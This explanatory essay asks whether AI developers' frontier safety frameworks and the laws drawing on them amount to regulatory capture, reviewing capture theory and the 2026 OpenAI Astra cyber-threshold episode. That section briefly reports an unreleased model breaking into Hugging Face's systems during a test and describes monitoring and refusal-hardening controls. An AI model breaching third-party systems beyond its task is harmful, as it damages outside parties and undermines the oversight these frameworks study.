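# Do AI developers' own capability thresholds and response plans amount to regulatory capture?

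## What capability thresholds and response plans are

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names dangerous capabilities its models might develop and states in advance how it will respond when a model develops one. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. Nine more companies had published similar policies by March 2025.

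The frameworks that set out AI developers' capability thresholds and response plans began as voluntary documents, but the EU, California and New York have since adopted rules that draw on them. Some critics see this as regulatory capture, meaning that the regulated industry's influence on policymakers has produced a policy outcome against the public interest. Defenders answer that the frameworks gave regulators concepts and methods they lacked. Critics who make the capture argument tend to assume that the ideas in the frameworks were the firms' own, so it helps to know what those ideas are and who came up with them.

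### What is in a framework

The core of a developer's safety framework is an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will carry out a response plan. A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. A response plan is the set of security, deployment or development measures that the developer has tied to that threshold.

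A developer first has to choose which dangers to cover. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers covered most often were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Companies differ on what else they include. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI used to track persuasion but dropped it in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because it did not meet the criteria there. The framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI defines severe as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling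 AI Safely*, an early review of the Anthropic and OpenAI documents, pointed out that everyday harms such as disinformation fall under a company's other policies.

Developers derive capability thresholds from threat models, which describe how a particular kind of person, or the model itself, could use an ability to cause a disaster. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow them, and calls the results "critical capability levels". Capability thresholds differ from compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute that lawmakers use to decide which models a rule covers. Most capability thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. An exception is one of the two tests for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which requires AI progress to run at double its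 usual rate, plausibly because of the automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

A developer then has to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests with cut-off scores fixed in advance, and adds "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous ability. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a finished model.

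The response plans range from protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to restricting who may use the model, to halting its development or deployment. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve policies and weight security in eleven. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Only nine had capability thresholds; those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not. These figures cover only what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it.

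The remaining parts cover who decides and how the policy may change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same danger, the board and the trust must approve the assessment. A related clause in OpenAI's policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

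All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for revision. Anthropic's board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust. The company had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026.

The table compares the three best-known frameworks, using the biological threshold as an example. The Google DeepMind column describes the version that METR compared in December 2025.

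| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025; revision announced August 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons (known and novel); misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
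| A biological threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons of catastrophic potential | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm at a severe scale |
| What follows | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, attack testing and security measures at least as strong as today's | Security controls to OpenAI's "High" standard, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Weight security and deployment safeguards, with conditions for halting deployment and development |

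Anthropic now publishes two sets of measures for each threshold: its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Critics count this as one of several retreats, discussed in the section on whether the frameworks keep regulation weak.

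### One threshold at work

In 2026 a model reached OpenAI's upper threshold for cyberattacks, called "Critical". A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". OpenAI's planned response is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for this level. In April 2025 it had not specified them, but it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

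OpenAI staff compile the test results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold by weighing all the evidence, not just the scores, including how far to trust the tests. It can ask for a deep dive before deciding. It then judges whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group may consult outside experts, but nobody outside the company has a vote.

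On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and put all of the model's agentic uses, where it acts with some independence, under automatic monitoring.

OpenAI was sure of its verdict by 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a fresh version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, that had become public only that summer. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that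 nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying machine. OpenAI presented the verdict as the company's own and did not name the people who reached it.

The halt was partial, and Astra was only one of its causes. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events and reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Smaller-scale work then continued under tighter controls, while the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

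OpenAI released the model to the public on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the measures it had taken by then, including encrypting saved copies of the model, making the model harder to talk out of its refusals, and monitoring every outside use in which the model operates tools. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first.

In August, after the episode, OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress and that most of the existing text dated from 2023.

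### Where the idea came from

METR dates the concept to its own work in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. An organisation's account of its own originality deserves some caution, but the Federation of American Scientists gives a compatible one. In September 2023, ARC Evals published a post explaining the reasoning behind responsible scaling policies and their basic structure. The post disclosed that ARC Evals had helped Anthropic write its policy, which had come out a few days earlier. ARC Evals had also already tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release.

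A non-profit supplied the design for these policies and worked out the first one with Anthropic, whose models it tested. The simplest version of the capture argument, that companies wrote their own rules alone, is therefore wrong, though not wildly so, because Anthropic issued the policy under its own name and kept the power to change it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, that first policy paired levels of capability with required protections called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time.

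Within weeks, the British government asked the leading developers for their policies on "Responsible Capability Scaling", ahead of the AI Safety Summit it held in November 2023. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection AI all published answers. In its statement for the summit, OpenAI described a Preparedness Framework that it had not finished. It published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023. The Federation of American Scientists found that the framework used new vocabulary but was similar in structure to the ARC Evals outline. The Federation preferred OpenAI's name for this type of policy, arguing that "responsible scaling" assumes scaling will continue.

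The larger push came in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks. Four more signed later. When METR first compared companies' policies that August, it had three to work with, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it counted twelve, and noted similar documents from IBM and Samsung. The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments, a public request made with governments present, did more to spread the practice than the example of the first few firms. It also means that officials were asking for these documents well before any law required one.

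Laws followed, and GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Companies have started to write separate documents to address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy, and Anthropic (2026) still called the policy a "voluntary framework" when it released the third version in February 2026.

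## What regulatory capture means and what the charge must prove

Whether the rules that draw on AI developers' frameworks amount to regulatory capture depends partly on how they came about and partly on what the term means. Economists developed the idea to explain rules that protect established firms from competitors. Later writers also applied it to rules that an industry had weakened. Critics of the AI rules make both accusations, which require different evidence.

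### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it governs and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Unlike a company, a government can compel people. Stigler expected industries to want four things from that power: subsidies, limits on new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and help with fixing prices.

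An industry might prefer limits on rivals to money because it would have to share the money with every newcomer to the business. American quotas on imported oil are an example. By Stigler's figures, they cost consumers $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, while refiners would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it. An industry can win such a policy in a democracy because each voter loses too little to look into it, while the industry gains enough to reward a political party with votes and money.

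In one test, Stigler checked whether the interests of railways and farmers predicted how strictly each American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Every state had such limits by the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks, while farmers wanted to keep using them. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. That is decent evidence that interests mattered, but road quality was a proxy for public concern about damage to highways, so the result can't be attributed to railways and farmers alone.

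Stigler's article became the standard reference for capture, although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) reviewed what economists had added since. Many of them now used a three-tier model in which a legislature oversees a regulator, which oversees a firm that knows more about its own business than either of them. The firm gains if the regulator keeps quiet about what it finds out. The review also covered jobs for former regulators, lobbying through selective information, and outright pressure.

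Models of capture developed faster than the evidence for them. In the conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which they edited, Moss and Carpenter recall that Dal Bó himself called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Part of the problem came from Stigler, who recommended in a later note that scholars deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects. In the book's introduction, Carpenter and Moss object that this makes capture far too easy to find. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

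Carpenter and Moss define capture as the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
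- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or that it benefited from regulation, is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would come to share the railways' view as it aged. The letter shows only what one man with an interest in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured their regulator. An AI executive's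 remark that regulation would suit the company likewise shows only what the executive expects.

Carpenter and Moss admit that they will miss some real cases of capture by requiring intent. They accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently much more common.

### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the regulation is still worth having after its costs and the public's losses from capture are subtracted from its benefits, and strong if it is not. In the simplest case, a regulation is worth having if the result is above zero. For example, suppose a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4. If capture destroys 2 of the benefits, the public is still 4 better off than with no rule, so the capture is weak. If it destroys 7, the public is 1 worse off, so the capture is strong.

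Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, suffer from weak capture, and that strong capture is rare. If they are right, a critic who finds some weak capture in the AI rules has probably found nothing unusual. The charge becomes interesting when the critic can say how much the public lost.

Stigler worried about what Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture, in which established firms use rules to keep rivals out. In corrosive capture, firms make rules weaker than the public interest requires, or get rid of them. They think corrosive capture has been more common for several decades. One tool they cite is federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

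The distinction matters for the remedy. Many people who allege capture conclude that there should be less regulation. Dickinson (2026) makes this argument against AI-specific laws in *Law Proofing the Future*. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would rather have courts apply existing general law case by case. Strong entry-barrier capture would support less regulation, but corrosive capture would call for better rules to replace the ones firms have weakened. If the capture is weak, repealing the rules would leave the public worse off.

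### A definition in two parts

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapts the academic definitions to AI policy. It defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome can be a rule that is too weak, no rule, a high barrier to entry, lax enforcement, or a poor federal policy that pre-empts state policies. The influence can come through any of fifteen mechanisms, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials, and agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems and options policymakers consider.

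A charge of regulatory capture must show that a company's influence caused a bad outcome. Influence alone is not enough, because regulators need some of it. Companies know things about their models that nobody else knows, and if every successful suggestion from a company counted as capture, good rules would be included along with bad ones. Governments can also write bad rules without help, out of haste or ignorance or because voters wanted them, and limits on lobbying would not improve those rules. Even when there is both influence and a bad outcome, they may be unrelated. A company might lobby hard over one clause of a law while the harm comes from another clause that officials wrote on their own.

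Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, the two-part definition from Wei and colleagues has no separate requirement of intent. Suppose company researchers sincerely believe that their capability thresholds are the best available. Officials who meet them often come to agree and write a law based on those thresholds, which turns out badly. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's views and believe they are serving the public. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if the firms had deliberately set out to shape the officials' thinking for private benefit at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues can count it without that intent. Their definition suits the AI case better because outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, though evidence of intent still helps to show that influence caused the result.

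Capture is easy to confuse with several things that often accompany it. Lobbying is an activity that can fail, or can succeed in getting a good rule passed. Self-regulation involves no policymaker. An honest regulatory error harms the public, but the industry did not cause the error.

Expert advice is harder to separate from capture. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on complex industries, where regulators must get specialised information from the firms. The regulators' decisions can look friendly to industry even when they are pursuing the public interest, and those decisions may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* goes further, presenting a formal model in which the chance to sway a regulator gives the industry a reason to produce useful information, so a regulator whom nobody could sway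 might learn less.

### Four cases

Suppose an AI company persuades a government to require developers to test, before any release, whether a model could help with biological weapons. The company drafts much of the rule. The tests then catch a dangerous model at modest cost. The company had a lot of influence and may have profited from the rule, but the public gained, so this is not capture.

In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Later writers blamed established stations for wanting to limit competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record and found no evidence that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision. Even if the decision was a mistake that left listeners worse off, it does not count as capture, because nobody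 has shown that the industry caused it.

Two of the truck laws that Stigler studied show both influence and harm. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern for the roads cannot explain this, since a heavy truck wears them down however many stations it serves. Stigler considered the railways' part in these rules "incontrovertible". Shippers lost a cheaper way to move goods, and the railways kept the business. This fits the two-part definition, though Carpenter and Moss would presumably still want evidence of what the railways did.

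Suppose a non-profit invents a safety practice, several companies adopt it, and a law then copies the companies' version. This case is the closest to the real one because of METR's part in the first frameworks. Whether it counts as capture under the definition depends on further facts. There is no capture if legislators compared the practice with alternatives and chose it on its merits, but there may well be if the companies diluted the idea and then pressed legislators to accept the diluted version. The non-profit's independence also matters, because Wei and colleagues include indirect influence, in which an industry works through researchers, think tanks or private standard-setters.

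### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely set out the whole charge. In full it runs as follows:

1. AI developers devised the capability thresholds and response plans.
2. Public rules took them over.
3. The developers' influence, and not policymakers' independent judgement, explains this.
4. The resulting rules serve the developers at the public's expense, either
   - (4a) by shutting out competitors, or
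   - (4b) by being too weak.

If all four premises hold, the rules are a case of regulatory capture. Premises 3 and 4 matter most because they match the two parts of the definition.

Dated documents and drafts can show who devised the thresholds and plans (premise 1). The test is whether a company defined a threshold before anyone outside had proposed it. METR's work on the basic design is a partial example of an earlier outside proposal, which counts against the premise. But the companies did supply much of the specific content, such as the point at which OpenAI considers a cyber ability "Critical". A critic could drop this premise and still make the charge, because an industry can capture a regulator with an idea that came from someone else.

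Testing whether public rules incorporated the companies' frameworks (premise 2) requires comparing the texts. Shared definitions, lists of dangers and procedures would support the premise, while thresholds that legislators wrote themselves would count against it. A law that requires every developer to publish a framework but lets each one choose its own thresholds falls in between, because it adopts the form of the frameworks but leaves their content to the companies.

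The causal claim (premise 3) is the hardest to establish. The critics' case would be stronger if successive drafts moved towards the companies' wording after private meetings, or if officials testified that they had wanted something else and gave way. Published reasons for preferring this approach to others would weaken the case, as would strong support from groups with no stake in the companies. The British government's request for such policies in 2023 shows that officials wanted them before any law, but not where the officials got the idea.

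A match between a rule and an industry's wishes proves little by itself. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, another chapter of the same book, Carpenter observes that the public's interest and the industry's can happen to coincide. Company opposition is also ambiguous. A firm that fights a bill and loses has not captured anyone, but it may have if the result is a much weaker law.

To establish the claim about competitors (premise 4a), critics of the AI rules need evidence that compliance costs keep out capable rivals and that the gain in safety is too small to make up for it. Showing that a rule costs small firms proportionally more is not enough, because such a rule can hurt competition and still benefit the public on balance. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of such rules from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug companies must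 prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms bear the expense more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. The critics' case would be weaker if the AI rules exempted small developers, or if compliance costs were trivial beside the price of training a frontier model.

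Established firms' approval of a rule they already follow is also weak evidence of capture. After large American textile companies met the federal limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes. The economist W. Kip Viscusi took this as a sign that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could explain the same stability.

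To show that the rules are too weak (premise 4b), a critic has to name a stronger rule that was feasible and would have done more good than harm. The best evidence would be a requirement that legislators dropped under industry pressure, followed by the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Evidence that companies comply without changing anything they do would also help. If the rules forced companies to take costly precautions they had previously avoided, that would count against the premise. The capture is weak, in Moss and Carpenter's sense, if the inadequate rule is still better than nothing, and strong if the rule does net harm, for instance by displacing a better one.

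Premises 4a and 4b can both be true, although the people who hold them usually want opposite reforms. A law could require paperwork that a large company can easily afford and a small one can't, and still do almost nothing to make either company's models safer.

### Two difficulties with the charge

People disagree about what the public interest is. The experts whom Wei and colleagues consulted named fourteen goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation and competitiveness. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about a strict testing rule, which may look like capture to someone who cares most about open competition and like a success to someone who fears a catastrophe.

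Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests defining the public interest by the statutes that elected legislators have passed, then asking whether an agency has departed from them under industry pressure. That works for the EU's Code of Practice, which critics can compare with the AI Act it is supposed to implement. It works less well for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, where the complaint is about the statute itself. Critics of those laws have to defend some other standard, such as a weighing of costs and benefits, and Carpenter warns that an inefficient rule is not necessarily captured.

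A voluntary document also cannot be a captured regulation. When Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy, wisely or selfishly, no policymaker has decided anything. The charge has to concern what public authorities do with such a document. They might copy it into law, accept it as proof of compliance, or decide that no law is needed because it exists. This last result is called forestalling when companies use voluntary measures to bring it about. Forestalling can be capture, since Wei and colleagues count the absence of regulation among capture's possible outcomes, but it is hard to prove because a critic has to show that officials would otherwise have acted.

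Wei and colleagues also cautioned in 2024 against concluding that anyone had already captured American AI policy, because the debates were still going on. Critics can now examine enacted laws, though a law's text does not show how strictly officials will enforce it.

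## How company practice can shape what regulators consider

Premise 3 of the capture argument, that the developers' influence explains why their frameworks became part of public rules, is hard to test because so much of that influence happens in private. A legislator who read Anthropic's policy, met its staff and then voted for a similar law may have given in to pressure, found the policy convincing, or wanted such a law all along.

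To study corporate influence, researchers have interviewed people who work on AI policy, categorized news articles, and counted the evidence that companies and others submit to federal agencies. They have learned a fair amount about how influence works but much less about its effects.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues based their study of capture on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, grantmakers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them European. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The table lists some of the mechanisms and the number of interviews in which each was named as important in AI policy.

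| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and options officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, briefings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Reaching officials through researchers, for instance by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing mainly favourable ones | 9 |
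| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Reaching officials through news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which probably raised all the counts. It doesn't explain the gap between counts of 15 and 1, since the unpopular mechanisms were presumably on the list too. The sample is small and includes referrals. Leaving out company staff avoided an obvious source of bias but excluded the people who know what the companies were trying to do.

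Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. At the time, nobody was yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU. Anthropic's policy was about four months old, and OpenAI's was only a few weeks old. The interviewees' views are therefore evidence about a debate and can't settle whether the companies' ideas later determined the content of any law.

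### Agenda-setting

A company can set the agenda without asking regulators for anything, by publishing a practice such as a list of capability thresholds with a response plan for each. Officials who have to propose a rule look for something that already exists and that at least one company has shown it can carry out. The published practice meets both needs, so it becomes the starting point, and everyone else's proposals look like departures from it. Options that nobody has worked out in similar detail may drop out before legislators vote.

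An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that company announcements, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, in effect set the agenda for regulation. The leader of another think tank thought companies also used these announcements to persuade policymakers that they were building the technology thoughtfully. These two remarks are the study's most direct support for the idea that safety frameworks shaped regulation. The other interviewees who named agenda-setting discussed much else, including the argument that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China.

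Wei and colleagues noted that self-regulation can often be beneficial. They also said they did not mean that such agenda-setting is always harmful or that companies make voluntary commitments thoughtlessly.

Timing is part of why company practice could plausibly shape what regulators consider. A policy executive at a European think tank said the most important stage might be the one before anyone has drafted a proposal, because it determines what the draft looks like. Companies published the first frameworks early enough for them to be available to policymakers in California and New York at that stage.

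Companies can also influence which harms regulators consider. An AI ethics researcher complained to Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of ethics, when it is a tiny part of the problem. Capability thresholds could narrow attention in a similar way, because they cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a law modelled on them would tend to cover the same dangers and leave out discrimination or job losses. Whether that is a distortion depends on the law's purpose. Someone who thinks catastrophes are the main reason to regulate frontier models will see it as a sensible division of labour.

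A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics far better than a critic does. An expert at a British think tank worried that this turns a political question into a technical one and shuts out groups with a stake in the answer. This could plausibly happen with capability thresholds. Few legislators could say whether OpenAI has set its "Critical" level for cyberattacks too high, though they may well have a view on whether a company should set it at all. Wei and colleagues grant that technical discussion can also improve rules.

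Companies were not alone in putting capability thresholds and response plans on the agenda, which complicates the charge of regulatory capture. METR helped design them, and the British government asked for such policies early on. To show that companies captured the agenda, a critic would have to name an option that officials would otherwise have taken seriously, such as requiring a licence to train the largest models, and show that the companies' frameworks displaced it.

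### Control of information

Regulators depend on companies for facts as well as ideas. According to Dickinson, policymakers know they lack expertise, so they turn to those who have it, and in AI these are mostly large companies with a stake in the answer.

Interviewees said companies use this position by choosing what to withhold and what to publicise. OpenAI, for example, published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Companies may also answer official enquiries slowly or incompletely. One think-tank leader said companies choose which examples of responsible practice to share, partly to make regulation seem less necessary and partly to shape officials' idea of good practice. Publishing a safety framework could serve both purposes.

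The dependence is unusually deep for capability thresholds. With Astra, OpenAI defined the level, ran the tests and judged the results. An official who doubted that judgment would have needed access to the model and people able to test it. But the framework and the announcements gave outsiders information that OpenAI could have kept to itself. Without them, the public would not have known that the company had such a threshold, let alone that a model had crossed it. Publishing a framework narrows the information gap, though the company still decides what the framework includes.

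Expertise inside government reduces its dependence on companies, but companies sometimes fund those technical posts too. The former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be because the experts bring the industry's views into government, or because they can tell which proposals would not work. It would be hard to tell which from an interview. Wei and colleagues recommend public funding for expertise in government and civil society, along with reporting requirements that would let officials check what companies tell them.

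### The appearance of consensus

An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei and colleagues that industry consensus was "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to industry. Trade associations help create the impression of consensus when they speak for a whole sector. Two European interviewees said the largest companies may have the most say in what these associations decide, so the associations can present a few firms' preferences to officials as the whole sector's.

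Safety frameworks can produce the same effect without an association. A legislative aide who read METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies could reasonably have taken the elements they shared as the settled view of the people who build the technology.

But governments had helped produce that agreement through the Seoul commitments. If officials later took the number of frameworks as a sign that industry had converged on the right approach, they were partly seeing the result of their own request. The companies also agreed less than it appeared, since three of the twelve policies had no capability thresholds.

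Agreement on frameworks also did not necessarily extend to laws. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private. The industry had many lobbyists to convey its private views. By one count that Wei and colleagues cite, it employed 85% of those working on AI issues in Washington in 2023.

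A law based on company frameworks has at least two possible explanations. Companies may have wanted it, as the former staffer suspected of large firms, because turning their existing practices into regulation would spare them further spending on compliance. Or they may have preferred no law and accepted this one as the least unwelcome. Company influence matters in both cases, but in the second, the companies didn't get their first choice.

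### Legal endogeneity

Companies can also influence a law after it has passed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied American laws against discrimination at work, which did not precisely define discrimination or specify what employers had to do. Employers decided for themselves how to comply, and the law gradually came to mean what they were already doing. Scholars call this legal endogeneity, because the content of the law comes from inside the organisations it is meant to govern.

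Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, summarise Edelman's theory and its extension to privacy law by the legal scholar Ari Waldman. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators pass a law with vague terms, or one that demands procedures and leaves the results open.
2. Companies' lawyers and compliance staff decide what the law requires, and set up policies, offices and paperwork to match.
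3. Regulators have nothing more specific to go by, so they increasingly accept these structures as evidence of compliance.
4. Judges mention the structures in their decisions, later treat them as relevant to whether a company has complied, and may finally treat having them as compliance.

Waldman's example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which forbids companies to process personal data without one of six justifications. One is the company's "legitimate interests", which the law barely describes, so companies have a lot of room to argue for a meaning that suits them. The later steps can go wrong with something like a website's privacy policy. A judge can easily check that the policy exists, but can't tell from that what happens to anyone's data.

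Ahlawat and colleagues argue that AI policy is open to the same process, and that overly vague regulation "will very likely lead to deference to standards proffered by industry". This is a prediction by analogy. For their own research, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviews covered how much these people could change their employers' products, not how regulators or courts treat company policies.

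They do support one step of the argument, that a company can have impressive structures that change little. The ethics staff introduced review processes, documentation and testing tools, but they rarely had authority over products. One product manager said that fairness work had virtually no chance if it would seriously harm the product and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term.

In other interviews, several participants said legal duties were the most effective way to get a product team to act. One said that if a single lawyer called something a regulatory requirement, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ahlawat and colleagues therefore want legislators to write more specific standards with real penalties, and to take advice from academics and civil society as well as industry.

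The theory fits safety frameworks imperfectly. Edelman's employers built their structures in response to a law, whereas AI developers had theirs before there was one, which gives them a head start. If a law requires "appropriate" safeguards against catastrophic misuse, the companies have already written down what they consider appropriate. A regulator with a small staff may find it easier to check that a developer has followed its own document than to assess whether the safeguards work. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does fit the theory, because it was written with legal requirements in mind. Whether the theory's prediction comes true depends on what regulators and courts do with such documents.

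Regulators could defer to company practice without any lobbying. The compliance staff could all be sincere, and the officials might merely be busy. Whether such deference counts as capture depends, as with cultural capture, on whether the definition requires intent.

### Capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map the industry's methods more systematically in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, drawing on earlier research on industries such as tobacco and oil, reports by campaign groups, and ten months of weekly discussions among seven experts. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms.

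The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 they had gathered on capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, chosen to cover the negotiations over the EU AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found at least one mechanism in all 25 articles from their own collection and in 64 of the 75 Reuters stories.

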